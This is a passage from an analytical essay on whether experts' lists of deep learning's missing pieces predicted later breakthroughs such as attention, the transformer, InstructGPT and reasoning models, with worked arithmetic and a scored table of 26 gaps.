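Other designs could also meet this requirement. In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft trained image networks of up to 152 layers by adding each block's input to its output, which provides a path with a factor of 1 through the depth of the network. Another option was to shorten the path by giving the network direct access to the first word when it produces its answer, so that the signal doesn't have to pass through a hundred steps. The transformer, which later displaced the LSTM in language models, uses both ideas. Hochreiter's arithmetic established what any remedy had to achieve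 and led to the LSTM, which served for about twenty years, but it couldn't show which remedy would last.

### From a translation bottleneck to the transformer

In 2014 the new neural translation systems used two recurrent networks. One read the source sentence and compressed it into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, and the other wrote the translation from that vector. A thousand numbers had to serve for a sentence of five words or of fifty, and the translations got worse as sentences got longer. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio conjectured that the fixed-length vector was the bottleneck. They kept a separate vector hⱼ for every source word, and before writing each word of the translation their network formed a weighted average:

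c = Σ aⱼhⱼ, where aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

The score sⱼ measures how relevant source word j is to the next word of the translation. If three source words score 2, 0 and 0, their weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so the average consists mostly of the first. This method is called attention, and the network learns the scoring along with the rest of its parameters.

Attention raised the system's BLEU score on English-to-French translation from 17.8 to 26.8. BLEU measures overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100. The decline on long sentences also largely disappeared, which supports the diagnosis better than the average score does, because a fixed-size bottleneck should do the most harm on long sentences.

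Attention wasn't the only possible fix for the bottleneck. In the same year, Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le at Google kept the single vector and fed in the source sentence backwards, which put its first words close to the first words of the translation. This raised their score from 25.9 to 30.6. They could also have made the vector longer. Researchers learned that attention was the better answer by trying it.

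Attention began as an addition to recurrent networks. It became the basis of a paradigm shift in 2017, when Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced the transformer to fix a different problem, slow training. A recurrent network can't process the fiftieth word until it has finished the forty-ninth, which leaves idle most of a chip that could do thousands of calculations at once. Vaswani and colleagues removed the recurrence and kept the attention, so that each layer could process all the words of a training sentence together. Their larger model trained for three and a half days on eight graphics processors and scored 28.4 BLEU on English-to-German translation, more than two points above the previous best.

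Someone who identified slow sequential training as the gap in 2016 could have predicted a network that processes words in parallel, but choosing among such networks would have been harder. A month before the transformer paper, Jonas Gehring and colleagues at Facebook published a fast translation system that used convolution, the method behind the image networks of the time, to combine each word with its neighbours. It beat the best recurrent systems, but the transformer overtook it within weeks.

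A forecaster in 2016 would also have needed to start from the gap of slow training, an inefficiency that was less prominent than the lack of common sense or the inability to learn from a few examples. People who worried about those two gaps had little reason to study how translation systems used graphics chips. Yet GPT-3, which narrowed both, was a transformer, and training it would have been far harder with a network that had to process its training text one word at a time.

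### Deliberate reasoning

In December 2019 Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who had worked on attention, gave a talk at NeurIPS called "From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning". The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had popularized the terms. System 1 thinking is fast and intuitive, like recognizing a face, and System 2 thinking is slow and deliberate, like multiplying 17 by 24. Bengio argued that deep learning was good at System 1 thinking but lacked System 2, and that it coped badly when circumstances differed from those in its training.

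Bengio's remedies came from a theory of conscious thought. A person reasoning consciously holds only a few concepts in mind at once and can usually put them into words. Bengio therefore proposed networks that use attention to select a few high-level variables at each step. He wanted to build them from modules that work mostly independently and exchange information only when needed. He also wanted models to learn which variables cause which, using the fact that an intervention usually changes only a few of them. He wanted to do all this within deep learning, without returning to hand-written symbols and rules.

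The method that succeeded was much simpler. In January 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google published chain-of-thought prompting. They put eight examples in the prompt, as OpenAI's engineers had done with GPT-3, but wrote out the intermediate steps for each one. The model then wrote out steps for new problems too. OpenAI and DeepSeek later used reinforcement learning to make their models better at such reasoning, in o1 (September 2024) and R1 (January 2025).

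| Comparison | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's PaLM, without and with worked steps in the prompt | Grade-school word problems (GSM8K) | 18% | 57% |
| GPT-4o and o1 | American olympiad qualifying exam (AIME 2024) | 12% | 74% |
| DeepSeek's base model, before and after reinforcement learning | The same exam | 16% | 71% |

The last row is the most informative, because DeepSeek's engineers specified so little about how the model should reason. This version, called R1-Zero, received rewards for correct final answers and the right format, with no human examples of reasoning to imitate. During training, its answers grew longer, and it began to recheck its work and try other approaches. The engineers also tried rewarding individual steps and using a tree search like those in game-playing programs. Both methods seem closer to what people mean by deliberation, but neither worked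 well enough at large scale, much as one would expect from Sutton's bitter lesson.

Bengio correctly identified deliberate reasoning as a gap before GPT-3 existed, and it became the main advance in language models between 2022 and 2025. He was also partly right about the kind of method that would close the gap, since reasoning models use attention and express their steps in words. He had ruled out neuro-symbolic AI, which other informed people expected. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued for it in a debate with Bengio the same month as Bengio's talk. Reasoning models do run programs as tools, but their reasoning came from training a network.

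He was wrong about the exact method. The published methods for building reasoning models include no separate component for causal variables, and although many of these models use mixture-of-experts, companies adopted it to save computation. Part of the gap he described may also remain, since he wanted systems that cope with changed circumstances, and the first scores on ARC-AGI-3 were very poor. Someone using his forecast in 2019 to decide what to build would have had the right goal but poor guidance on how to reach it.

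If he had tested written reasoning in 2019, the results would probably have suggested that it was the wrong method. The idea already existed in 2017, when Wang Ling and colleagues at DeepMind trained networks to write out the steps of algebra problems, with modest success. But Wei and colleagues found that writing out steps did not help small models and often made them worse. The benefit appeared at around 100 billion weights, and GPT-2, the best-known language model of 2019, had 1.5 billion.

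### The hardware lottery

Even when researchers identify a gap correctly, their choice of method to close it can depend on things unrelated to the gap, such as which computers they have. Hooker calls it a hardware lottery when an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

Her main example is deep learning itself. Most of its algorithms existed by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were poorly suited to them. Neural networks rely mainly on matrix multiplications, which can be split into many simple calculations that run at the same time. An ordinary processor runs its instructions more or less in sequence and gets its data through a narrow channel from memory. Engineers built special chips for neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s, but these had no consumer market to pay for their development. Graphics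 processors, developed for video games, solved the problem because they do many simple calculations in parallel. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognize cats. A year later another group did the same task with two cores and four graphics processors.

Software favoured the rivals too. Hooker notes that AI students had to learn LISP or Prolog for much of this period, and both languages suit logical rules much better than neural networks. Someone comparing the two approaches in 1990 would have seen real differences in results, but the tools caused part of those differences.

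Capsule networks are a more recent case and test the third premise directly, because their inventors started from a gap. Image networks of the 2010s were poor at handling rotated objects and at representing how parts form wholes. Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Hinton designed capsules in 2017 to do both well. The design ran reasonably well on ordinary processors, but two Google engineers, Paul Barham and Michael Isard, reported in 2019 that it ran very badly on the accelerators that researchers use for large networks. Capsules never became a leading method. Hooker doesn't claim that they would have succeeded on other hardware, and she admits that such counterfactuals are hard to assess. The case does show that a method designed to close a known gap can start with a disadvantage unrelated to that gap.

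Methods that don't suit existing chips may now be at a greater disadvantage. By Hooker's 2020 figures, a new chip costs $30–80 million, takes two to three years to develop, and pays for itself only if its use lasts more than about three years. Chip designers therefore optimize for methods that already have customers. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies this worry to text diffusion, which starts from masked or scrambled text and refines many tokens at once, whereas most language models write one at a time. If chips suit today's transformers too closely, text diffusion might lose even if it is the better method in the long run. However, many text-diffusion models contain transformers and use much the same operations, which weakens the example.

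*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers write algorithms for hardware that is still in development, which also gives manufacturers a reason to build it. How well a method will suit future hardware is also more predictable than the word "lottery" suggests, because chips take years to design. A forecaster can know roughly what most AI computers will do well three years from now. Given five remedies for the same gap, she should favour the ones that consist mainly of large matrix multiplications. The transformer looked promising by that test from the start.

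### Methods that pay off only at large scale

Researchers usually try a new method on small networks first, because large training runs are too expensive for experiments. This works if a method that saves half the computation in a small run also saves half in a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether savings carry over like this. It measured each improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, which is 10 if the new method needs a tenth of the computation to reach the same error.

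Most improvements were small and did not depend on scale. Better activation functions, normalization and optimizers each gave a gain of less than 2 in most cases, and less than 10 all together. The change from the LSTM to the transformer was different. The transformer's gain was 7.9 at an easy error target and 29 at a harder one that took more computation to reach. Extrapolated to the training runs of 2017, the gain was about 77. For the budgets of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a gain of 352 to the switch from the LSTM to an early transformer, out of a total of 3,360 from all the improvements they counted. Since gains multiply, they compare logarithms:

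ln 352 / ln 3,360 ≈ 0.72

One change of architecture accounts for 72% of the explained progress. A second scale-dependent change, a better rule for dividing computation between model size and data, brings the total to 88%.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gave the transformer a much smaller role, estimating a gain of about sevenfold, or 20% of all progress in algorithms over nine years. It based this estimate on statistics from 230 published models, which differed in many ways at once. Gundlach and colleagues trained comparable networks themselves, but the largest had only 29 million weights, and they extended their fitted curves from 10¹⁶ operations to a 2023 budget about a million times larger. They also acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the difference. The transformer's exact share of progress is therefore very uncertain. There is better evidence that its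 advantage grew with scale, because this appears in the measurements before any extrapolation.

A method of this kind can even start out less efficient than the standard one. Suppose a new design is half as efficient at 10¹⁶ operations, but its relative efficiency rises tenfold with every thousandfold increase in computation. It will be five times as efficient at 10¹⁹ operations and fifty times at 10²², but a laboratory that tested it only at 10¹⁶ would reject it. Something similar may have happened with speech. According to *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, a 2021 study found that the LSTM could beat the transformer on some tasks. Gundlach and colleagues cite the same speech study for the finding that transformers improve faster as they grow.

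A forecaster can partly correct for this by testing remedies at several sizes and comparing how fast each improves. But rates of improvement measured on small networks can also mislead. OpenAI's 2020 rule for dividing computation between model size and data gave too little to data, partly because OpenAI had derived it from models that were too small. DeepMind corrected the rule in 2022. Forecasts about an untried remedy should have wide margins of error, because experts can misjudge scaling even for the transformer, which they use every day.

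### Crowding around successful ideas

A remedy's chance of success also depends on how many people work on it. Suppose a gap has two possible remedies. One extends the current method, and each team that tries it has a 1% chance of making it work. The other is unfamiliar, but each team has a 2% chance. If sixty teams try the extension and two try the alternative, and their chances are independent, the extension has about a 45% chance of succeeding (1 − 0.99⁶⁰) and the alternative has about a 4% chance (1 − 0.98²). The extension is more likely to succeed because more teams try it, and studying the gap alone would not reveal that.

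Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, looked for this sort of crowding in 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. They took the ten most distinctive keywords from each abstract and used the Gini coefficient to measure how unequally papers were spread over them. The coefficient is 0 if every keyword gets equal attention and approaches 1 if a few get nearly all of it. It had been flat for decades, including the years after deep learning's breakthrough in 2012, but rose from 0.26 in 2017 to 0.33 in 2025. Over the same period, AI's share of computer science papers rose from 40% to more than 55%.

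They also followed 3.7 million researchers between three broad subfields: AI, systems and theory. Of 918,862 moves, 54% ended in AI. Lu and colleagues describe the typical mover into AI as mid-career, which is hard to reconcile with their own numbers. Their model puts the peak at an age of 31.8, and they define academic age as years since a first publication, so a researcher at the peak would be well over 50.

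Lu and colleagues counted each noun in the papers' titles and abstracts as one idea. They called an idea established once it had appeared in at least ten papers a year for two years running, and dead once it had failed to meet that standard for three years. New ideas became more common after the 2012 breakthrough and again after the transformer, but each rise was followed by a decline. They fitted the number of active ideas to a curve that rises towards a ceiling. Each breakthrough raised the ceiling, but the number later fell below it, modestly in the first cycle and severely after the transformer. They found a similar cycle in structural biology. They argue from this that a successful paradigm uses up the variety of ideas from which its successor would have to come.

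The evidence is stronger for crowding than for exhaustion. Popular AI (2026), in *Study of 7.2 million papers*, points out that a noun is not the same as a scientific idea, since researchers can describe new methods in familiar words. Computer scientists, for example, used the word "attention" long before it named a part of a neural network. Lu and colleagues got similar results with phrases instead of single nouns, but old phrases can also describe new methods. Popular AI adds that investment and computing power were growing at the same time, so the study can't show that the transformer caused the narrowing. It also notes that the study leaves out unpublished work in companies. Lu and colleagues say they have too few years of data to make a definitive claim about the period since large language models took off.

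Lu and colleagues also suggest how crowding could sustain itself. Several conferences now require people who submit many papers to review more of them. In a simulation of 100 scientists, five of whom submitted about ten times as many papers as the others, this rule made accepted papers cluster around the interests of those five. The result depends heavily on the settings, since simulated reviewers penalized a paper's distance from their own interests 7.5 times as heavily as its distance from its author's expertise, which was the simulation's measure of low quality. They present the simulation as an illustration of a possible mechanism, not a prediction.

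Crowding makes some forecasts easier, because if most researchers work on extensions of the transformer, the remedy for the next gap is likely to be one of those extensions, even if it isn't the best available. A forecaster can learn this by counting papers, without studying the gap. A remedy that replaces a central part of the recipe is harder to foresee, because few people are working on it and its early results may be poor. Lu and colleagues think the beginnings of the next breakthrough are almost certainly already in the field, but don't think they can be reliably identified from publication data or reviewers' verdicts. Their data cover words, citations, reviews and careers, so they don't show whether someone with a precise diagnosis, like Hochreiter's in 1991, could do better.

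## How past lists of missing pieces have fared

The fourth premise of the argument from missing pieces is that the next paradigm shift will close the gap the forecaster has named. One can check this against the record by taking an old list of gaps and seeing what became of each item, or by taking a past change in AI and looking for people who had named the gap and the remedy beforehand. Forecasters look much better under the second check, mostly because it looks only for forecasts that came true.

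### Five lists

In 2015 the best results in deep learning came from supervised learning, in which people label every training example. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), reviewing the field for *Nature*, expected unsupervised learning, which needs no labels, to become far more important in the longer term. They also expected progress from vision systems that learn where to look, from recurrent networks that learn which part of a text to attend to, and from combining deep learning with complex reasoning. For reasoning, they wanted operations on large vectors to replace the rule-based handling of symbols.

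Six years later, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton published a second list in *Deep Learning for AI* (2021). They accepted that scaling would improve existing systems a lot, but said that fundamental deficiencies would remain. Deep learning still needed too many labelled examples or, when it learned from rewards, too many trials. It performed poorly when conditions changed, and work on System 2 tasks, which take a deliberate sequence of steps, had barely begun. They wanted to fix these problems within neural networks, for example with groups of neurons that represent objects, weights that adapt at several speeds, and built-in assumptions from cognitive neuroscience.

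Others, including Lake, Ullman and colleagues in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), thought that networks needed more structure from the start. They noted that a small child already expects objects to persist and people to have goals, and builds causal models of what it sees, so it can learn new things from few examples. Their best example is Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player hops between moving ice floes to build an igloo. DeepMind's game-playing network trained for 924 hours and scored less than 10% of what a professional player managed after about two hours. Two of Lake's team watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and matched the professional within 20 minutes. They could also have switched at once to a new goal, such as dying as quickly as possible, which the network could not do without retraining.

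*Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (Marcus, 2018) lists ten problems with deep learning. Marcus traced many of them to a weakness he had found in 1997, when he trained small networks to copy binary numbers. He trained them only on even numbers, and they then copied 15 as 14. Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so the last input was 0 in every training example. The learning rule changes each weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, so the weights from the last input never changed, and the networks learned to always output 0 as the last digit. Marcus had long argued for hybrids of neural networks and symbolic systems, in which a rule such as "copy x" works for any x.

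Chollet published his list in May 2017 as *The future of deep learning*, a post on the blog of Keras, his programming library. He expected models to become more like computer programs, combining neural networks with loops, lists and searches. He thought that training them would require more than backpropagation, that software would design much of their architecture, and that the models would draw on a shared library of parts from earlier tasks. He called the post completely speculative.

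### Verdicts on 26 gaps

The table scores the main gaps from each list, including all ten of Marcus's. A gap counts as closed if leading systems of 2025 or 2026 routinely do what the critics said was missing, and as partly closed if they do it only in some conditions. A proposed remedy gets credit if it is the main reason the gap closed or partly closed, even if its proposer left out the details. "Disputed" means informed people disagree about whether the gap has closed or what closing it would involve. Marcus did not match remedies to problems, so the table lists his proposed hybrid models as the remedy for all ten.

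| List | Gap | Remedy named | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Dependence on labelled data | Unsupervised learning | Closed by that remedy |
| 2015 | Vision that chooses where to look | Convolutional and recurrent networks with reinforcement learning | Partly closed |
| 2015 | Understanding whole documents | Recurrent networks that learn to attend | Closed by another |
| 2015 | Complex reasoning | Operations on large vectors | Closed by that remedy |
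| 2016 | New concepts from a few examples | Reusable parts, learning to learn | Partly closed |
| 2016 | New games within minutes | Planning with a model of the game | Partly closed |
| 2016 | Intuitive physics | Infant-like starting knowledge | Partly closed |
| 2016 | Intuitive psychology | Infant-like starting knowledge | Disputed |
| 2016 | Causal understanding | Causal models of the world | Disputed |
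| 2017 | Abstraction | Networks combined with program parts | Partly closed |
| 2017 | Training through steps that block backpropagation | Reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and others | Closed by that remedy |
| 2017 | Hand-designed architectures | Automated design | Partly closed |
| 2017 | Starting afresh on each task | Shared library of parts | Partly closed |
| 2018 | Hunger for data | Hybrid models | Partly closed |
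| 2018 | Poor transfer to new situations | Hybrid models | Partly closed |
| 2018 | Hierarchical structure, as in grammar | Hybrid models | Closed by another |
| 2018 | Open-ended inference | Hybrid models | Closed by another |
| 2018 | Lack of transparency | Hybrid models | Open |
| 2018 | Little use of prior knowledge | Hybrid models | Closed by another |
| 2018 | Telling causation from correlation | Hybrid models | Disputed |
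| 2018 | Reliance on a stable world | Hybrid models | Partly closed |
| 2018 | Answers that cannot be fully trusted | Hybrid models | Open |
| 2018 | Difficulty of engineering | Hybrid models | Disputed |
| 2021 | Too many labels and trials | Self-supervised learning | Partly closed |
| 2021 | Changed conditions | Object-like groups of neurons, several speeds of learning | Partly closed |
| 2021 | System 2 tasks | Assumptions from cognitive neuroscience | Closed by another |

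The forecast about labels did best. Language models learn most of what they know in pretraining, where the text itself supplies the answers. Nobody could have labelled DeepSeek's 33 trillion training tokens by hand. Bengio and colleagues say this kind of unsupervised learning, now usually called self-supervised, is appealing because of how much information the data contain. A label that picks one of N categories conveys at most log₂N bits, or about 10 bits for a thousand categories, while text, sound and video contain far more to predict.

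Marcus's complaint that deep learning needs too much data is harder to judge. He illustrated human learning with an invented word, "schmister", for a sister over 10 and under 21. A person can use the word after one definition, and so can a current language model, so the example no longer shows a difference between them. But models needed an enormous amount of text to gain this ability, which makes his complaint about data truer than when he made it.

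Marcus had considered unsupervised learning and saw "no advance there towards open-ended inference". He also thought deep learning had little to offer on questions of common sense, such as whether Prince William is taller than his baby son. Language models answer such questions easily, using knowledge learned mainly from unlabelled text. They have also become good at long chains of inference. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, with proofs in ordinary language.

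ARC-AGI-3 is the closest successor to the Frostbite challenge as a test of playing unfamiliar games. Models improved greatly on it within six months, though its games don't require the quick reactions that Atari games do. It is less clear that models find the same abstractions as people. In 2025 Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues gave reasoning models simple grid puzzles and asked for the rule as well as the answer. Given the puzzles as text, the best models were as accurate as people, but their rules relied on superficial features more often than people's did.

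The evidence on physics and vision is mixed. In June 2025, researchers at Meta reported that most video models they tested did no better than chance at telling possible events from impossible ones in complex scenes, a task people found easy. That result is more than a year old, and language models answer written questions about falling objects well, so the gap seems partly closed rather than open. OpenAI's o3 can crop and enlarge parts of a picture while it reasons, much as LeCun and colleagues had imagined. But Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 only 4 of 10 points for visual processing.

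More test results might not settle the disputed items. Jennifer Hu, Felix Sosa and Tomer Ullman (a co-author of the 2016 list) argued in 2025 that researchers disagree about language models' grasp of other minds largely because they have not agreed what to look for. Some want a model to behave as people do, and others want it to work out its answers the way people do. Causation is similarly disputed, and RAND's 2026 review still lists it among the things some sceptics say language models lack.

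Two of Marcus's complaints still largely apply. Anthropic's researchers wrote in 2025 that their method for tracing a model's internal steps gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Later that year, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, among others, attacked 12 published defences against prompts that make models misbehave, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

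Companies have adopted Chollet's ideas in forms he did not describe. Reinforcement learning now trains models through steps that backpropagation can't pass through, such as running a program and checking its output, although backpropagation still computes the weight changes. One pretrained model serves thousands of tasks, but it does not keep adding to its own abilities afterwards. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025), language models propose changes to programs and software tests them. It sped up one calculation in Gemini's training by 23%. AlphaEvolve automates some design work, but it is far from choosing a whole architecture.

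### How far the count depends on judgement

Of the 26 gaps in the table, three were closed by the named remedy, five were closed by another, twelve were partly closed, two are open and four are disputed. The success rate depends mostly on how one counts the partly closed gaps. A generous judge could call them all closed and report 20 successes, while a strict one would report eight.

The score for remedies also depends on the judge. LeCun and colleagues get credit for reasoning because language models operate on large vectors, but every large neural network does that, so the forecast could hardly have been wrong unless deep learning had failed altogether. Chollet gets credit for reinforcement learning, but he named it as one of four alternatives to backpropagation. A stricter judge could reject both and count one correct remedy out of eight. A more generous judge could keep both and count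 four, adding the forecast about documents because the transformer kept attention and dropped only the recurrence.

On either count, the lists were more accurate about what would improve than about how. But language models improved at nearly everything people tested in those years, so a list of random weaknesses from 2016 might have done almost as well.

These are also not 26 independent forecasts. Reasoning appears in some form on four of the five lists. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton wrote two of the lists, Marcus thanks Chollet for comments on his, and Lake and colleagues thank Marcus for comments on theirs. If these researchers all overlooked something, it would probably be missing from all five lists.

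The transformer is the only paradigm shift since 2015 under the working definition. The lists of 2015, 2016 and 2017 all came before it, Chollet's by about a month, and none of them includes the gap it addressed, the slow word-by-word training of recurrent networks. Chollet came closest when he complained that backpropagation wasted computation, but he proposed training parts of a network separately. The fourth premise therefore failed for all three lists, and no shift has yet followed the lists of 2018 and 2021. The result is mixed under a broader definition of a paradigm shift. Few-shot learning, the next big change after Marcus's list, addressed his first complaint, but training on human feedback, the next after the 2021 list, addressed a problem that was not on it.

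### AlexNet and the remedy that came early

The other check starts from changes that happened. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, at the University of Toronto, entered a network now known as AlexNet in the ImageNet contest. Entrants had five guesses to identify which of a thousand kinds of object a photograph showed. AlexNet's error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which relied on visual features that people had designed.

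AlexNet had 60 million weights in eight layers. The first five were convolutional, which means that a small grid of weights slides across the image and responds to the same pattern wherever it appears. LeCun had been developing such networks since the 1980s, and most of the novelties in AlexNet made them easier to train. Older networks often used a smooth curve whose slope is never more than 0.25. Leaving the weights aside, a training signal that passes back through seven such layers shrinks to at most

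0.25⁷ ≈ 0.00006

of its original size. AlexNet's units output max(0, z), where z is the weighted sum, and the slope of this function is 1 whenever z is positive. Krizhevsky's team also switched off a random half of the units in two layers at each step, so that the network couldn't rely on any one of them, and trained it on shifted, mirrored and recoloured copies of the pictures.

These precautions were necessary because even ImageNet was small for such a network. At about 10 bits per label, the labels on its 1.2 million training pictures contained 12 million bits, while the network had 60 million weights. Fei-Fei Li and her collaborators had spent years building ImageNet, and online workers had checked the pictures. Without it, a network this size would probably have memorized its examples.

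Hardware was the other constraint. The team split AlexNet between two graphics cards because it did not fit in the memory of one, and training took five to six days. They wrote that their experiments suggested the results could be improved simply by waiting for faster cards and bigger datasets.

Supporters of deep learning had identified the gap and the remedy well before this. In 2007 Bengio and LeCun argued that methods with only one or two layers would need impractically many units for tasks such as vision, and that deep networks could do better. But many supporters expected unsupervised learning to make deep networks trainable, one layer at a time, with labels used only for the final adjustments. LeCun told Communications of the ACM that this worked very well with very fast machines and very large datasets. Krizhevsky's team omitted the unsupervised stage, though they thought it would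 help. Bengio and colleagues later explained that the new units had made it unnecessary for training deep networks.

Unsupervised learning still remained a favourite. KDnuggets' *Talking Machine* (2015), a report of a conversation among Bengio, Hinton and LeCun, carries the slogan that the future belongs to unsupervised learning, though LeCun conceded in the conversation that deep learning's commercial success had come mostly from supervised learning. Andrew Ng, another early enthusiast, recalls in *Unsupervised Learning Ascendent* that such ideas at first did little for practical performance and gained traction only later, as self-supervised learning. Someone who bet on unsupervised learning in 2007 would have been wrong about the breakthrough of 2012 and right about language models several years later. Whether that counts as a success depends on when they expected the bet to pay off, and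 few people recorded a date.

### InstructGPT and a gap from another list

GPT-3 could do many things, but it often did not do what people asked. When OpenAI's researchers asked it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced more requests like that one, such as explaining gravity to a six-year-old. That is a reasonable continuation of the text, since exercises on web pages often come in lists. A bigger model would mainly have been better at continuing text.

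In January 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI presented InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. They hired about 40 contractors. In the first of three stages, contractors wrote good answers to some of about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate such answers. In the second, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts from best to worst. Ranking nine answers gives 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 pairwise comparisons, so this was an efficient way to collect them.

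The researchers used the pairs to train a second network, the reward model, which gives an answer a score r. Its error on a pair is

−ln σ(r_better − r_worse)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If the reward model scores the better answer two points higher, σ is 0.88 and the error is 0.13. If it scores that answer two points lower, the error is 2.13. Training therefore pushes the scores towards the contractors' order of preference.

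In the third stage, reinforcement learning adjusted the language model to write answers with high scores. A model that only pursues a high score may find strange answers that the reward model overrates, so the researchers subtracted a penalty:

r − β · ln(p_new / p_old)

Here p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the current model and the model from the first stage give to the same answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that has become much more likely than before needs a higher score to offset the penalty. The researchers also mixed in some ordinary pretraining, because without it the model got worse at some standard language tests.

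OpenAI's contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion weights, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples. The additional training took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3. This evidence comes mainly from the preferences of a few dozen people, who agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. But the popularity of ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained in much the same way and released ten months later, suggests that the contractors' tastes were not unusual.

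This is the best example of researchers naming a gap and a remedy in advance. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind described the problem of goals that people can recognize but not write down. They had people compare pairs of short video clips, trained a reward model on the choices, and used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons. InstructGPT applied the same idea to language. However, none of the five lists includes this gap. Christiano and several of his colleagues worked on AI safety, where researchers worried that a capable system would pursue the wrong goal, while Lake and Marcus were asking why systems weren't more capable.

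### Five changes and their predecessors

Someone had also named the gap before each of the other three changes, and at least part of the remedy.

| Change | Gap named beforehand? | Remedy named beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning's breakthrough, 2012 | Yes | Yes, though with an unsupervised stage that AlexNet did not need |
| Transformer, 2017 | Yes, by translation researchers | In part: attention, usually with recurrence |
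| Few-shot learning by scale, 2020 | Yes | In part: large networks and unlabelled data |
| Training on human feedback, 2022 | Yes | Yes |
| Reasoning models, 2024 | Yes | In part: deliberate steps within deep learning |

The people who best described the gap in few-shot learning did not name the remedy. In his 2016 lecture *Deep Unsupervised Learning*, LeCun argued that very large networks would acquire a kind of common sense only by training on unannotated natural data. That year, Lake and colleagues discussed a similar hope, that enough data, varied tasks and computing power might be sufficient. They thought it deserved exploring but were not sure it was realistic. GPT-3 was closer to LeCun's idea, although he had in mind learning about the physical world as well as text.

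Someone predicted each of the five major changes, but that count leaves out the predictions that led nowhere. Suppose researchers have proposed 40 pairs of a gap and a remedy since 2005, and five of them became major changes. A reader who picked one of the 40 at random would have had a 12.5% chance of picking one of those five. The figure of 40 is invented and almost certainly too low.

People with good judgment made some of the failed predictions. Marcus quotes Hinton's 2017 warning that the "exponential inefficiencies" of convolutional networks might lead to their demise. Hinton's proposed remedy, capsules, did not catch on. The same year, Hinton told the news site Axios that he was "deeply suspicious" of backpropagation because it depended on labelled data. The field kept backpropagation and solved much of that problem by training mostly on unlabelled data.

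### Why old lists look better than they were

People remember lists selectively. If 100 researchers each pick five remedies at random from twenty, about 25 of them will have the eventual winner on their lists. Later writers will tend to quote those 25, who will seem to have predicted it even though everyone was guessing. The five lists above are also a biased sample, because famous researchers wrote them and others kept citing them. Less famous lists may have done worse, or they may have included slow training.

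Knowing the outcome also changes how people read the evidence. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of an obscure nineteenth-century war and asked how likely each of several outcomes had been. Those he had told that a particular outcome occurred rated it as more likely, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know. A reader who knows about GPT-3 will find it hard to give LeCun's 2016 lecture the weight it deserved at the time, when it was one opinion among many.

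Searching old papers also nearly always turns up a precursor. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy"* complains that the 2015 review in *Nature* overlooked earlier inventors, and insists that whoever popularizes a method should not get credit for inventing it. That may be a fair rule for assigning credit, but it is too generous for judging forecasts, because an obscure paper could not have helped a forecaster if nobody could have picked it out in advance.

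Long lists hit by chance. Suppose that researchers have a 20% chance of solving any given problem within five years. If the chances are independent, someone who lists ten problems has a probability of

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

of getting at least one success. Lists without dates do better still. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) likens Marcus's review to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's survey of AI decades earlier. Marcus himself had published a short version of his list in 2012, and in 2018 he wrote that many of its concerns remained valid. A critic who repeats a complaint for long enough will eventually see someone address it, and can then claim either that he was right all along or that the problem is still there.

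When an item is vague, people can claim both that the gap has closed and that it remains. "Difficult to engineer with" still describes AI models today, yet thousands of firms build products on them. Marcus's "schmister" and the Frostbite example are much more useful to a forecaster, because each came with a test that a system could pass. On the whole, the most concrete complaints on these lists have held up worst, but the people who made them deserve credit for being specific, since the vague complaints could not have been proven wrong.

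Naming a gap can also help to close it. Lake and colleagues asked researchers to adopt their two challenges. *Probing Physics Knowledge Using Tools from Developmental Psychology* (2018) cites them and borrows psychologists' method of checking whether infants are surprised by physically impossible events. Chollet built ARC around the gap he cared about and later co-founded a prize for solving it, and LeCun directed a large laboratory while recommending unsupervised learning. If such efforts succeed, the forecast comes true, but that may be only because influential people steered the field, so it doesn't show that the gap pointed to the remedy.

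Known gaps can also be neglected. Tsimenidis (2020), in *Limitations of Deep Neural Networks*, worries, as Marcus did, that engineers will ignore deep learning's weaknesses because finding new applications for it is easier. Whether a gap gets attention probably depends on whether closing it would make money. GPT-3's failure to follow instructions made a company's product less useful to its customers, so it was likely to attract more effort than a network's inability to copy odd numbers.

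### What a fair test would fix in advance

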